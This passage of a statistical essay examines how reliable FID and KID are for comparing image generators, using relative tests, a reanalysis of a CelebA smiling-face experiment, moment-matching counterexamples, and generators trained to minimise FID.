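The threshold works because, for large n, S approximately follows a normal distribution around the true difference, provided that P, Q and R are all different. S exceeds the threshold in a fraction α of trials if the two models are equally close, and less often if P is closer. A value below the threshold means only that the evidence for Q is too weak. To find out whether P is significantly closer, the developer has to repeat the test with P and Q swapped.

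Bińkowski and colleagues used such a test to adjust the learning rate during training. They regularly used KID to compare the current generator with the one from 20,000 updates earlier, and halved the learning rate after three comparisons in a row without a significant improvement.

The same method is risky with FID. The difference between two estimated FIDs equals the true difference on average only if the two biases are equal, and the reversal at 50,000 images shows that the biases can be far larger than the standard deviations. One could instead set a threshold by repeatedly shuffling the images between the two models and recalculating the difference. Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues (2018), in *Informative Features for Model Comparison*, judged that this would take too much computation, because every FID requires the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix.

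### Two face generators

Jitkrittum and colleagues compared relative tests with a bare comparison of FIDs. They trained one GAN on smiling portraits from CelebA and another on non-smiling ones, and kept 30,000 real portraits of each kind for the comparison. Each trial used samples of 2,000 images. They estimated FID by averaging over ten subsamples of 1,000.

They ran three relative tests, all on pool features and with α = 0.01. Rel-MMD is the test described above with a Gaussian kernel, and the KID version uses the cubic kernel. Rel-UME, their own proposal, compares the models only near chosen real images (10, 20 or 40 in this experiment), which makes it much faster. The table shows how often each method picked Q as closer to the real images. For FID, this is how often Q had the lower score.

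| Problem | P | Q | Real images | Rel-UME, 10 | Rel-UME, 20 | Rel-UME, 40 | Rel-MMD | KID test | FID | FID of P minus FID of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smiling GAN | Smiling GAN | Smiling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.53 | −0.045 ± 0.52 |
| 2 | Real smiling | Real smiling | Smiling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.04 ± 0.19 |
| 3 | Smiling GAN | Non-smiling GAN | Smiling | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −15.22 ± 0.83 |
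| 4 | Smiling GAN | Non-smiling GAN | Non-smiling | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.25 ± 0.75 |
| 5 | Smiling GAN | Non-smiling GAN | Half of each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.55 ± 0.82 |

In problems 1 and 2, P and Q are equally good by design. Comparing FID scores alone still favored Q in 53% of trials on problem 1 and 70% on problem 2, while the tests did so in at most 3%. The paper reports 10 trials for FID and 100 for the tests, but 10 trials can't produce a rate of 53%, so the precision of the FID rates is unclear.

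The error comes from the missing threshold rather than from FID itself. When the models are equal, any rule that must name a winner, including KID without a threshold, will favour Q about half the time. The error does a developer little harm, but it matters when a researcher publishes the lower score as evidence of a better method.

When the models clearly differed, FID correctly identified the better one. In every trial, the smiling GAN had the lower FID for smiling faces and the non-smiling GAN had the lower FID for non-smiling faces. Rel-UME with 10 comparison images found the better model in only 57% of trials of problem 4, so a test that requires stronger evidence can miss a difference that a direct comparison of FID scores detects.

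Problem 5 is harder to interpret. Each GAN covers only one of the two modes, so Jitkrittum and colleagues regard them as equally good. The smiling GAN's FID was lower by 4.55 on average, over five times the spread shown in the table, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The FID estimates for the two models may have different biases, which could be considerable with only 1,000 images per subsample. The smiling GAN may also have a lower population FID. Its FID was lower by 15.22 on smiling faces, while the non-smiling GAN's was lower by only 5.25 on non-smiling faces. The average of the two differences is −4.99, close to the result for the mixture. Jitkrittum and colleagues take the zeros in the last row as confirmation that neither model is better. But the tests could only detect an advantage for the non-smiling GAN, so they would also have given zeros if the smiling GAN were closer.

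### Tests for more than two candidates

Picking the lowest score from many candidates creates misleading differences. If five equally good models have estimates with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest error averages −1.16 and the other four average 0.29. The apparent winner therefore leads the rest by about 1.45 standard deviations on average, even though the models are equally good. A test that treats the winner as if the developer had named it in advance will too often report a difference that doesn't exist.

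Lim and colleagues developed two tests that allow for this. Both use the model with the lowest estimated distance as the reference and check whether each of the others is significantly worse. The tests can use MMD, or a different distance for models with a known density function.

RelMulti splits the images into two independent parts, picks the reference model with one, and runs the relative tests on the other. Any luck that helped the reference model win on the first part therefore doesn't affect the tests. With more than two candidates, RelMulti also tightens the thresholds with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of models declared worse that are in fact as good as the best.

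RelPSI uses all the images for both steps and adjusts the threshold instead. Because the winner is chosen for having the lowest estimate, the differences between its estimate and the others follow a truncated normal distribution, and RelPSI takes its threshold from that distribution. With two equally good models, for example, the loser's estimate minus the winner's can never be negative, so only the upper half of the normal curve is left. At α = 0.05, this raises the threshold from 1.64 standard deviations to 1.96. RelPSI limits the false positive rate, the expected share of equally good models that it wrongly declares worse.

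Splitting the images usually reduces a test's power to detect worse models more than raising the threshold does. If RelMulti tests on half the images, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2. Its threshold of 1.64 then equals 2.33 standard deviations for the full sample, compared with 1.96 for RelPSI. Lim and colleagues proved that, with two candidates and enough images, RelPSI detects worse models at least as often as RelMulti. Both tests remain valid if they start from the wrong reference model, but they detect fewer worse models.

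### Confidence intervals and bounds

Recent work offers statistical guarantees for scores, but mostly by changing the measure or adding assumptions. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) constructs confidence intervals for the difference between two models' KL divergences from the data. In simulations with 1,000 samples, its 90% intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time, but intervals from resampling the 2-Wasserstein distance did not match that rate. This distance compares the samples themselves, while FID compares Gaussians fitted to them, so the result suggests that resampled intervals for FID may also be unreliable but does not test them directly.

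Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models*, subtract a margin from each model's estimated Fréchet distance to get a value that, with high probability, is no higher than the population distance. Their algorithm repeatedly generates five images from the model with the lowest value, then updates that value. The margin shrinks as images accumulate, so the algorithm soon stops sampling from poor models. In their experiments, it did better than always sampling from the model with the best current estimate.

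The guarantee assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the margin depends on the model's own covariance matrix, which the algorithm has to estimate. A lower limit alone also can't prove that one model beats another, because that requires an upper limit for the apparent winner.

### Whether 50,000 images are enough

A defender of FID can reply that serious papers use 50,000 images, which makes these errors small. This is largely true of chance error. Chong and Forsyth evaluated each of five GANs 50 times and found standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. With a standard deviation of 0.05, two independent scores for equally good models will differ by more than 0.14 only one time in 20. The improvement from 8.04 to 4.40 in the StyleGAN paper is far larger than that, but the last change to the design lowered FID by only 0.02, a difference that chance could explain.

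The safe gap between two scores also depends on how much the models' biases differ. For a K of about 42,000, as with the ImageNet photographs, a 10% difference in K between two models moves their scores apart by 0.08 at 50,000 images, and a twofold difference by 0.84. Heusel and colleagues' result on CelebA, 12.5 against 21.4, would hold even if the biases differed much more. Their gap on CIFAR-10, 36.9 against 37.7, is well beyond chance error, but a difference in bias could account for it. Extrapolation can check such cases without new images.

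Even with 50,000 images, we can't tell which model is better from an FID gap of a few hundredths, such as the one between Hyun and colleagues' GAN and the slower model in their comparison.

More images can't show which training method is better, because training also involves chance. In *The FID Lottery*, researchers measured this variation separately from sampling error by training 25 copies of one image generator with different random seeds and scoring each copy on ten batches of 50,000 images. Scores for the same copy had a standard deviation of 0.14. The copies' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 and a mean of 34.74. Using ten times as many images per batch would reduce the standard deviation within a copy to about 0.04 but leave the one between copies almost unchanged. For a developer choosing between finished generators, only the variation between batches from the same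 copy is error.

The reply fails for evaluations that use few images. With 2,000 images, the bias is 25 times as large as with 50,000, and it would be about 21 points on ImageNet photographs. Lim and colleagues used 2,000 images per trial to compare mixtures of smiling and non-smiling faces.

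## The experiment with smiling and non-smiling faces

Lim and colleagues correctly reported a 73% error rate for the lowest-FID rule, but the figure is easy to misread because two of their five candidates were almost equally close to the real data.

### How the experiment worked

CelebA labels every portrait with 40 attributes, including whether the person is smiling. Lim and colleagues set aside some of the portraits for the reference samples, in which half the people were smiling. The candidates came from the remaining portraits, so no photograph could appear in both a reference sample and the candidate compared with it.

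Four of the five candidates supplied real photographs, with smiling faces in 60%, 40%, 51% and 52% of them, respectively. Only model 1 used generated images. Half came from each of the two face GANs that Jitkrittum and colleagues had trained, each on 84,822 portraits cropped to 64 × 64 pixels so that little but the face remained.

Each trial had four steps:

1. Draw 2,000 reference images and 2,000 images from each candidate, and compute their pool features.
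2. Estimate the FID of each candidate and record which is lowest.
3. Estimate the MMD of each candidate from the same images and record which is lowest.
4. Run RelPSI and RelMulti, both based on MMD.

RelPSI uses all the images to pick the model with the lowest MMD, while RelMulti uses only half of them. Both used a kernel that, like the Gaussian, gives a population MMD of zero only when the feature distributions are identical.

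Lim and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with new images. The table shows how often each method picked each model, and how often each model came out worse in the tests than the one with the lowest MMD.

| Model | Images | Smiling | Average FID | Lowest FID | Lowest MMD, all images | Lowest MMD, half the images | Worse by RelPSI | Worse by RelMulti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GAN | 50% | 27.86 ± 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
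| 2 | Real | 60% | 16.01 ± 0.19 | 39% | 2% | 8% | 39% | 18% |
| 3 | Real | 40% | 16.29 ± 0.20 | 3% | 3% | 10% | 28% | 19% |
| 4 | Real | 51% | 16.03 ± 0.18 | 27% | 52% | 37% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | Real | 52% | 16.01 ± 0.17 | 31% | 43% | 45% | 6% | 0% |

### What the 73% counts

Model 4 has the closest proportions among the real candidates, and FID picked it in 27% of trials. The other 73% are errors, but they include the 31% of trials in which FID picked model 5, which is almost as close. In a sample of 2,000, model 4 has 1,020 smiling faces and model 5 has 1,040. If the experimenters drew smiling and non-smiling faces at random instead of fixing the counts, the share of smiling faces in each sample would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, more than the 1-point difference between the two models.

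MMD also did badly by the same strict count. It failed to pick model 4 in 48% of trials with all the images and in 63% with half of them. With half the images, it picked model 5 more often than model 4.

It is fairer to treat models 4 and 5 as equally good and count only choices of models 2 and 3 as errors, since their proportions are off by ten percentage points. FID made these errors in 42% of trials, compared with 5% for MMD on all the images and 18% for MMD on half of them. These differences are too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 trials.

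FID's 42% rate of clear errors is poor. Blind picking among the four real candidates would give a clear error in 50% of trials on average, and could give 42% by chance in 100 trials. FID barely distinguished a 60:40 mixture from a nearly even one.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Lim and colleagues asked whether the better results came from the new tests or simply from using MMD instead of FID. For the choice of model, the improvement came from using MMD. The columns for the lowest MMD show the choices made before any test, so they are directly comparable with the column for the lowest FID.

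The tests often had too little evidence to rule out the worse mixtures. RelPSI classified model 2 as worse in 39% of trials and model 3 in 28%, and the rates for RelMulti were below 20%. A developer who used either test would often have been left with all four real candidates, which is reasonable when 2,000 images are too few to tell them apart.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has no ground truth for which candidate is best, but they designed it so that the proportions would strongly indicate the answer. This works well for the four real candidates, which differ only in their proportions.

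### FID never picked the GAN

Proportions alone can't be used to rank all five models. Model 1 would come first because its proportions are exactly right, but its images are visibly artificial, and it scored poorly on both FID and MMD. Its average FID was nearly 12 points above those of the serious candidates, a gap more than 20 times the reported spread of its score.

All the candidates that FID wrongly preferred consisted of real photographs, so the experiment is not evidence that FID prefers bad images to good ones. The result concerns small differences in the proportions of smiling and non-smiling faces between candidates whose images are equally good. Two late snapshots of the same training run might differ in this way. The experiment used only one dataset, one attribute and one sample size.

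### The population FID of a two-mode mixture

To find out whether population FID would have picked the right model, we can calculate it for a simplified version of the candidates. Suppose that smiling and non-smiling faces have different mean features but the same covariance matrix C. Let d be the vector from the non-smiling mean to the smiling mean. If a share p of the faces are smiling, the mixture has

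mean = (non-smiling mean) + p·d

covariance = C + p(1 − p)·dd′

Here dd′ is the matrix of pairwise products of the entries of d. It appears because faces in a mixture vary between the two modes as well as within them. This extra variation is greatest for an even mixture and disappears if all the faces belong to one mode.

If half the faces in the reference set are smiling and the candidate's share is ½ + e, the means differ by e·d, which adds e²‖d‖² to FID. The covariance matrices differ by only −e²dd′, because p(1 − p) = ¼ − e².

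The contribution from the covariances is tiny. Chen and colleagues use a standard identity by which the covariance term of FID is the smallest possible squared distance between two matrices M and N for which MM′ and NN′ equal the two covariance matrices. Any valid pair therefore gives an upper limit. One such pair puts C^½ in both matrices and adds a final column of ½d to the first and √(¼ − e²)·d to the second. The two matrices differ only in that column, so the covariance term is at most

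(½ − √(¼ − e²))²‖d‖²

For a 60:40 mixture, e is 0.1 and this limit is about 0.0001‖d‖², while the means contribute 0.01‖d‖². The covariance term therefore adds 1% at most, and

population FID ≈ e²‖d‖²

This is zero for an even mixture and rises equally on both sides. It ranks model 4 first and model 5 second, with models 2 and 3 tied behind them. Population FID orders the models correctly in this simplified case, but it would misorder some other mixtures.

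The assumption of equal covariances matters little. If smiling and non-smiling faces vary by different amounts, the covariance term also grows roughly as e², making the curve steeper. The 60:40 and 40:60 mixtures would no longer have exactly the same score, but even in an extreme case with a single feature, their covariance terms would differ by only about a fifth.

Population MMD ranks the candidates in the same order without any assumption about covariances. MMD compares averages of kernel similarities, which change linearly with the proportions, so the squared MMD between a candidate and the reference is exactly e² times the squared MMD between smiling and non-smiling faces. Since both exact measures rank the candidates correctly, the difference between 42% and 5% must come from estimating them with 2,000 images.

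### Reconstructing the average scores

The reported averages do not follow the symmetrical curve. Models 2 and 3 are equally far from an even mixture, but model 3 scores 0.28 higher. If the ± values are standard deviations over 100 trials, the uncertainty in that gap is about 0.03, so the asymmetry is real.

A curve with a constant, a slope and an e² term can describe the four real candidates. Its coefficients follow from the table:

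1. Models 2 and 3 have the same e², so the slope alone accounts for the difference between them. It is (16.01 − 16.29) / 0.2 = −1.4.
2. The average of models 2 and 3 is 16.15. The slope cancels out of this figure, which leaves the constant plus 0.01 times the coefficient of e².
3. Models 4 and 5 average 16.02 at a mean e of 0.015. Removing the effect of the slope gives a constant of about 16.04.
4. The remaining 0.11 in the second step gives a coefficient of about 11 for e².

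The result is

average FID ≈ 16.04 − 1.4e + 11e²

| Model | e | −1.4e | 11e² | Average from the curve | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.140 | 0.110 | 16.01 | 16.01 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.140 | 0.110 | 16.29 | 16.29 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.014 | 0.001 | 16.03 | 16.03 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.028 | 0.004 | 16.02 | 16.01 |

The curve is lowest at e = 1.4/22, or about 0.064, so a mixture with about 56% smiling faces would, on average, have had a lower FID than an even one. But the curve is reconstructed from four rounded averages, and a curve with three coefficients will nearly always fit four points well. Given chance error in the averages, the coefficient of e² could easily be 9 or 13, and the minimum could be anywhere from about 55% to 58%.

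Tests by Jitkrittum and colleagues give some independent support for the coefficient of e², which should equal ‖d‖² if the simplified model is right. The smiling GAN scored 15.22 lower than the non-smiling GAN on smiling faces, and the non-smiling GAN scored 5.25 lower than the smiling GAN on non-smiling faces. If the two GANs differ by the same vector d as the real faces do, the means contribute 2‖d‖² to the sum of these two differences. Half the sum is 10.2, close to the coefficient of 11. Any bias that belongs to one GAN or one set of real faces cancels out of the sum. The agreement could still be partly luck, because the covariances also affect these scores and a GAN may exaggerate or understate the difference between smiling and non-smiling faces.

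### Why the slope must be bias

Population FID is zero at e = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope there must be zero, since otherwise the curve would go below zero on one side. The −1.4e term and the constant of 16.04 therefore come from the estimate. Model 4's population FID is only about 0.001, so almost all of its score of 16.03 is bias.

A reference set that was really 56% smiling would produce the same curve, but the MMD results make that explanation unlikely. FID picked model 2 thirteen times as often as model 3, while MMD, which used the same images and has an unbiased estimator, picked the two about equally often (2% and 3% with all the images, 8% and 10% with half of them). RelPSI declared model 2 worse more often than it did model 3.

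The most likely reason for the slope is that smiling faces vary less in their features than non-smiling ones. In the expansion by Chen and colleagues, the main bias term grows with the feature variances. A candidate with more smiling faces would then have a smaller bias, which lowers its score and can outweigh the penalty for having the wrong proportions.

The difference in variance would not have to be large. Multiplying a candidate's covariance matrix by a factor c, with the reference unchanged, multiplies the bias in the covariance term by √c. A slope of −1.4 on a bias of about 16 then requires the variance of smiling faces to be lower than that of non-smiling faces by about 17% of the average. This is plausible because "not smiling" covers many expressions, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

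The face experiment appears to show the kind of error that Bińkowski and colleagues constructed from artificial features, but with real photographs and population FIDs close to zero. The error is milder here because the bias gives model 2 about the same score as models 4 and 5, rather than a clearly better one.

### How much was chance

The population FID of a 60:40 mixture is only about 0.11 higher than that of a 50:50 mixture, while the spread in the table is 0.17 to 0.20 for each real candidate. The noise was similar when Jitkrittum and colleagues compared two equally good samples of real faces.

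A simple calculation shows that this noise is enough to explain the choices. The calculation assumes that each score is drawn independently from a normal distribution, with the reported average as its mean and the reported spread as its standard deviation. The table compares how often each model would have the lowest FID under this assumption with how often it did.

| Model | Smiling | Calculated | Reported |
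|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 34% | 39% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 5 | 52% | 33% | 31% |

The figures agree within the precision that 100 trials allow. Lim and colleagues do not define their ± values, but this agreement suggests that the values are standard deviations across trials.

The same calculation can separate chance error from bias. Without the slope, models 2 and 3 would each win about 15% of trials, giving a clear-error rate of about 30%. With the slope, the calculated rate is 38%. Chance error therefore causes most of the clear errors, while the bias adds some and explains why nearly all of them favour model 2.

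Subtracting the bias from each score would stop FID from favouring smiling faces, but most of the clear errors would remain. Averaging the scores over many trials would reduce the noise, but the 60:40 mixture would still score the same as the two nearly even ones. Larger samples reduce both the bias and the noise.

### What larger samples should change

If the slope and the constant are both bias, they should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of images n grows, while the coefficient of e² stays at about 11. With 20,000 images per sample, the curve would become

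average FID ≈ 1.60 − 0.14e + 11e²

The minimum would move from 56% smiling to between 50% and 51%. Model 4 would have the lowest average score, about 0.1 below model 2's. By this calculation, model 4's average should fall below model 2's at around 2,300 images and below model 5's at around 8,500.

These thresholds are rough and probably too low. The 1/n rule works best when there are many more images than features, and here there were 2,000 images for 2,048 features. The rule can fail badly with small samples. In the medical imaging paper *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), where every group had far fewer than 2,048 images, extrapolating from subsets of 150 images recovered only 36% of the gap to the score for a group's full sample. At such sizes the bias grows more slowly than 1/n as the sample shrinks, so a straight line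 through the scores underestimates how much they will fall when more images are added.

The chance error should also fall with more images, and quickly for very close candidates. In the expansion by Chen and colleagues, the covariance error has one part proportional to the sampling error and another that depends on its square. The first part vanishes when the candidate's covariance matches the reference, so the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Ten times as many images should reduce a spread of 0.19 to between 0.02 and 0.06. Even at 0.06, clear errors should occur in fewer than 10% of trials.

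For a GAN, the improvement is easier to check against published figures. One of the GANs Chong and Forsyth evaluated had the same general design as those in model 1 and also produced CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels. Its FID had a standard deviation of 0.06 at 50,000 images, compared with 0.49 for model 1 at 2,000. The two experiments used different generators and handled the reference set differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

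However, the strict error rate would hardly improve, because the population FIDs of models 4 and 5 differ by only about 0.003. With 20,000 images, choosing by FID would still miss model 4 in about half the trials. Even if the spread shrinks at the faster rate, picking model 4 over model 5 in 95% of trials would take roughly 250,000 images per sample, more than CelebA contains.

Repeating the experiment with 20,000 images per sample would be a good test of the reconstruction. If the 60:40 mixture still had the lower FID in a third of trials, bias and chance error could not be the main explanation.

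## The view that means and covariances are not enough

Population FID uses only means and covariances, so a bad model that happens to match those of the data scores 0 and ranks above a good model whose means or covariances are very slightly off.

### A model with an FID of 0 and a missing mode

Suppose real images fall into four equally common modes, and a single feature equals −3, −1, 1 or 3 depending on the mode. The feature has mean 0 and variance (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The table compares the data with two models that produce these modes in different proportions.

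| | Share at −3 | Share at −1 | Share at 1 | Share at 3 | Mean | Variance | Average of x³ | Population FID | Population KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Model B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0 | 5.16 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.077 |

Model A never produces the third mode and produces the second twice as often as it should, but its FID is 0. Model B produces the modes in nearly perfect proportions and has an FID of (√5.16 − √5)² ≈ 0.0013. Anyone who chooses the model with the lowest population FID will therefore choose model A.

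Total variation distance shows how large the mistake is. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, which equals the share of a model's images that would have to change mode to make the proportions right. The distance is 0.33 for model A and 0.02 for model B.

The third moment, the average of x³, is 0 for the data and 4 for model A. With one feature, KID includes the squared difference between third moments, so model A has a KID of 4² = 16. Model B differs from the data only in its second moment, and its KID is 3 × 0.16² ≈ 0.077, so KID correctly ranks model B as better.

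Model A's shares differ from the true ones by −1/12, 3/12, −3/12 and 1/12. These errors sum to zero, and still do if each is first multiplied by x or x², so the mean and variance match the true ones. The sum is not zero if each error is multiplied by x³. Four shares that must add up to 1 leave three free choices. Matching the mean and variance uses up two, so the proportions can still be wrong in one way without changing FID.

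The example is limited because with 2,048 features there are many more conditions to meet. The means of the modes are affinely independent if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. Up to 2,049 points can be affinely independent in 2,048 dimensions, compared with two on a line. If a model produces the right images within each mode but gets the shares wrong, its overall mean moves by the sum of each mode's mean times the error in that mode's share. When the means are affinely independent, that sum is zero only if every error is zero, so wrong shares always change the mean and the population FID is above 0.

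The 1,000 classes of ImageNet could meet this condition. Smiling and non-smiling faces meet it whenever their mean features differ, so matched moments can't explain the errors in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. But the condition doesn't guarantee the right ranking. If the means are nearly dependent, a large error in the shares may barely move the overall mean. The condition also doesn't apply to a model whose images within a mode are wrong.

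### Swapped features and class-aware distance

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a counterexample with ten classes from the test images of MNIST. They computed 1,024 features for each digit with a small network trained to classify digits, and then altered the features in four steps:

1. Find the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the features vary along them.
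2. Rescale every component to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Swap each image's values on the first two components.
4. Undo the rescaling and convert the components back into features.

After the second step, the components are uncorrelated and all have the same mean and variance, so the swap doesn't change the mean or covariance. The Fréchet distance between the original and altered features is therefore exactly 0, even though the features of individual digits have changed.

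The researchers turned the altered features into pictures by adjusting pixels until the network's output came as close to those features as possible. Many of the pictures look like two digits at once. Their Fréchet distance from the test images was 72.8, while samples from a partly trained GAN scored 73.1 and looked much better. The researchers had picked GAN samples with a similar score, so the gap of 0.3 means little, but the example shows that two sets of very different quality can have nearly the same distance. The pictures did not closely match the test images' means and covariances, since their score was far above 0, and the features came from a digit classifier instead of Inception-v3.

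Liu and colleagues proposed measuring each class separately. Their class-aware distance uses the classifier's probabilities to calculate a mean and covariance for every digit, then averages the ten resulting Fréchet distances. It rose from 0 to 539.8 for the altered features. It was 468.6 for the ambiguous pictures and 201.4 for the GAN samples.

However, an average over classes doesn't account for how common each class is. If every point in the four-point example is a class, any model that produces all four gets a class-aware distance of 0, whatever its proportions. Model A never produces one of the classes, so its distance for that class is undefined. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their distance isn't designed to detect dropped modes, and add the KL divergence between the real and generated class shares. In the example, the divergence is infinite for model A and about 0.0008 for model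 B.

The method also requires class labels and many images per class. The class-aware distance between MNIST's training and test digits was 99.8, compared with 22.0 for the ordinary Fréchet distance. Much of that is probably sampling error, because each class has only about 1,000 test images for estimating the covariances of 1,024 features.

### How few images can match the moments

For any data distribution that varies at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. *What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026) gives a short proof. If the data aren't Gaussian, the second distribution can be the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. If they are Gaussian, it can be a distribution that takes only finitely many values.

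*MIND* (Berthet, Wu et al., 2026) gives a construction that works for any data. It places two points on each principal component, on opposite sides of the mean, at a distance equal to the square root of the total variance. Each pair of points has a probability equal to its component's share of the total variance. With 2,048 features, this takes 4,096 points, so a generator that could produce only 4,096 different feature vectors could have a population FID of 0.

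It might be impossible to find images with exactly those features. For example, pool features can't be negative, but some of the points may have negative values. Berthet and colleagues tried to get close by taking 4,096 copies of a single picture and changing the pixels of each copy to push its features towards one of the points. The changes were too small to see, so the set still looked like one picture repeated thousands of times, but its FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value.

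### Visual noise that scored better than photographs

Chen went further, starting with 512 noise images of 64 × 64 pixels and adjusting their pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of an ImageNet reference set. The results still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out photographs scored 58.6. With CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the held-out photographs 76.0. On ImageNet, KID was also slightly lower for the noise than for the photographs, though very close to zero for both.

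This ranking depends on the small sample. Real photographs have a population FID of 0, so no images can score lower when the samples are large enough, and the 58.6 is entirely sampling error. The noise images avoided most of that error because, unlike the held-out photographs, they were optimised to fit the same reference set that Chen used for scoring, including its chance peculiarities.

Another of Chen's comparisons shows how large this advantage is. After reducing the Inception features of CIFAR-10 to 128 components, Chen drew random values from a Gaussian fitted to the reference sample. They scored 1.16, while held-out real features scored 2.52. A gap of about this size is expected, because the held-out score contains sampling errors from two independent sets of photographs. The fitted Gaussian reproduces the reference set's errors, so its score contains only the errors from drawing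 new values.

In a further experiment, Chen removed the advantage by drawing fresh samples from a constructed distribution instead of fitting each sample to the reference. The distribution has two clusters, and its mean and covariance match those of real CIFAR-10 features.

| Images per sample | FID of the two-cluster features | FID of held-out real features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
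| 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

Multiplying each score by the sample size gives between 48,600 and 50,000 in all four cases, which is what we would expect if both population FIDs are 0 and the scores are entirely bias. As the number of images grows, the wrong distribution's score falls to 0 as fast as the right one's. A test that doesn't rely on means and covariances distinguished the two distributions in all 20 trials with 2,000 images.

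The noise experiment shows that pictures can be tuned to a particular reference set. The two-cluster experiment shows that FID can't detect some differences, no matter how many images are used. That experiment used artificial features, though, and Chen did not produce pictures to go with them.

### Training generators to lower FID

Ordinary training lowers FID only indirectly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used the Fréchet distance itself as the training loss. A reliable estimate of the distance needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step can handle only about a thousand. The paper's method, FD-loss, therefore keeps running averages of the generated features and their products over many steps. Each step uses these averages to calculate the distance but adjusts the generator using only the current batch.

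FD-loss was applied to generators already trained with other methods. These generators produce an image in a single pass, as GANs do, but they are not GANs. On ImageNet, the best FID was 0.72, compared with 1.68 for real validation images.

That score is also below the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues got for 50,000 random training photographs. The 0.85 is all bias, so if the two calculations are comparable, the lower score must come from a smaller bias. The bias may be smaller because Yang and colleagues generated exactly 50 images per class, which removes the chance variation in each class's share of the images.

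To test whether a lower FID meant better images, they trained copies of one small generator to reduce the Fréchet distance measured with different image networks. They scored each copy by FID and by an average of the Fréchet distances from six networks, including Inception-v3. Before averaging, they divided each network's distance by its distance for real validation images, so real images score 1.

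| Features used in training | FID | Average over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features improved the images, but the version with the lowest FID did not look best. In their own judgement of the samples, Yang and colleagues found better object structure in the versions trained with newer networks, some of which had a higher FID than the original generator. Their study of human preferences, with 2,929 votes from 17 people, tested only generators trained on the three networks in the second-last row. People preferred these to the original generators, but they preferred real photographs to the best of them, a larger model with an FID of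 0.77, even though FID ranks that model ahead of the photographs.

The damage was greater when Yang and colleagues, as a deliberate stress test, trained the same small generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images developed obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the average over six networks rose from 13.70 to 50.66. They report that many models in their early experiments also produced poor images, with FIDs from 0.9 to 2.1. A developer choosing by FID would have preferred any of these models to the original generator.

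These results prove that FID can fall while images get worse, but not that ignoring higher moments is the cause. Every row in the table uses a Fréchet distance, so the better-looking versions also came from matching only means and covariances. They differ from the lowest-FID version in their features, which suggests that the choice of features did more harm here than ignoring higher moments.

Later work by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation*, also supports this view. They trained neural networks to estimate the means and covariances. On the largest one-step generator, their method had a better average over six networks than FD-loss (1.75 against 1.89) but a worse FID (0.85 against 0.77). Matching the two moments on raw pixels gave results without coherent structure, while matching them in a space built from the features of a trained image network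 gave an FID of 3.13.

In text-to-image generation, their best model scored 0.846 on GenEval, a test of how well images follow instructions. A competing model, trained with an MMD that in principle matches all moments, scored 0.826. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of higher moments, but it gives no sign that leaving them out hurts performance.

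*AdvFD* (2026) still compares only means and covariances, but it changes the features during training. One network adjusts the features to increase the Fréchet distance while the generator is trained to reduce it, much as in a GAN. Multiplying all the features by c multiplies the distance by c², so the method also normalises the features to prevent the network from increasing the distance just by making them larger. The four-point example shows why new features can help. If we add x³ as a second feature, model A's mean on it is wrong by 4, so its Fréchet distance rises from 0 to at least 16.

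### Adding the third moment

The most direct repair is to add a term for the third moment to the FID formula. Luzi, Jenne and colleagues (2023) do this in *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-generated Image Features*, and call the result the Skew Inception Distance. They rescale the features to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, then average the product of every combination of three features across images. They take cube roots of these averages to make their scale comparable to that of the other terms, and compare the real and generated values. In their experiments, the new distance either followed FID or agreed better with human perception.

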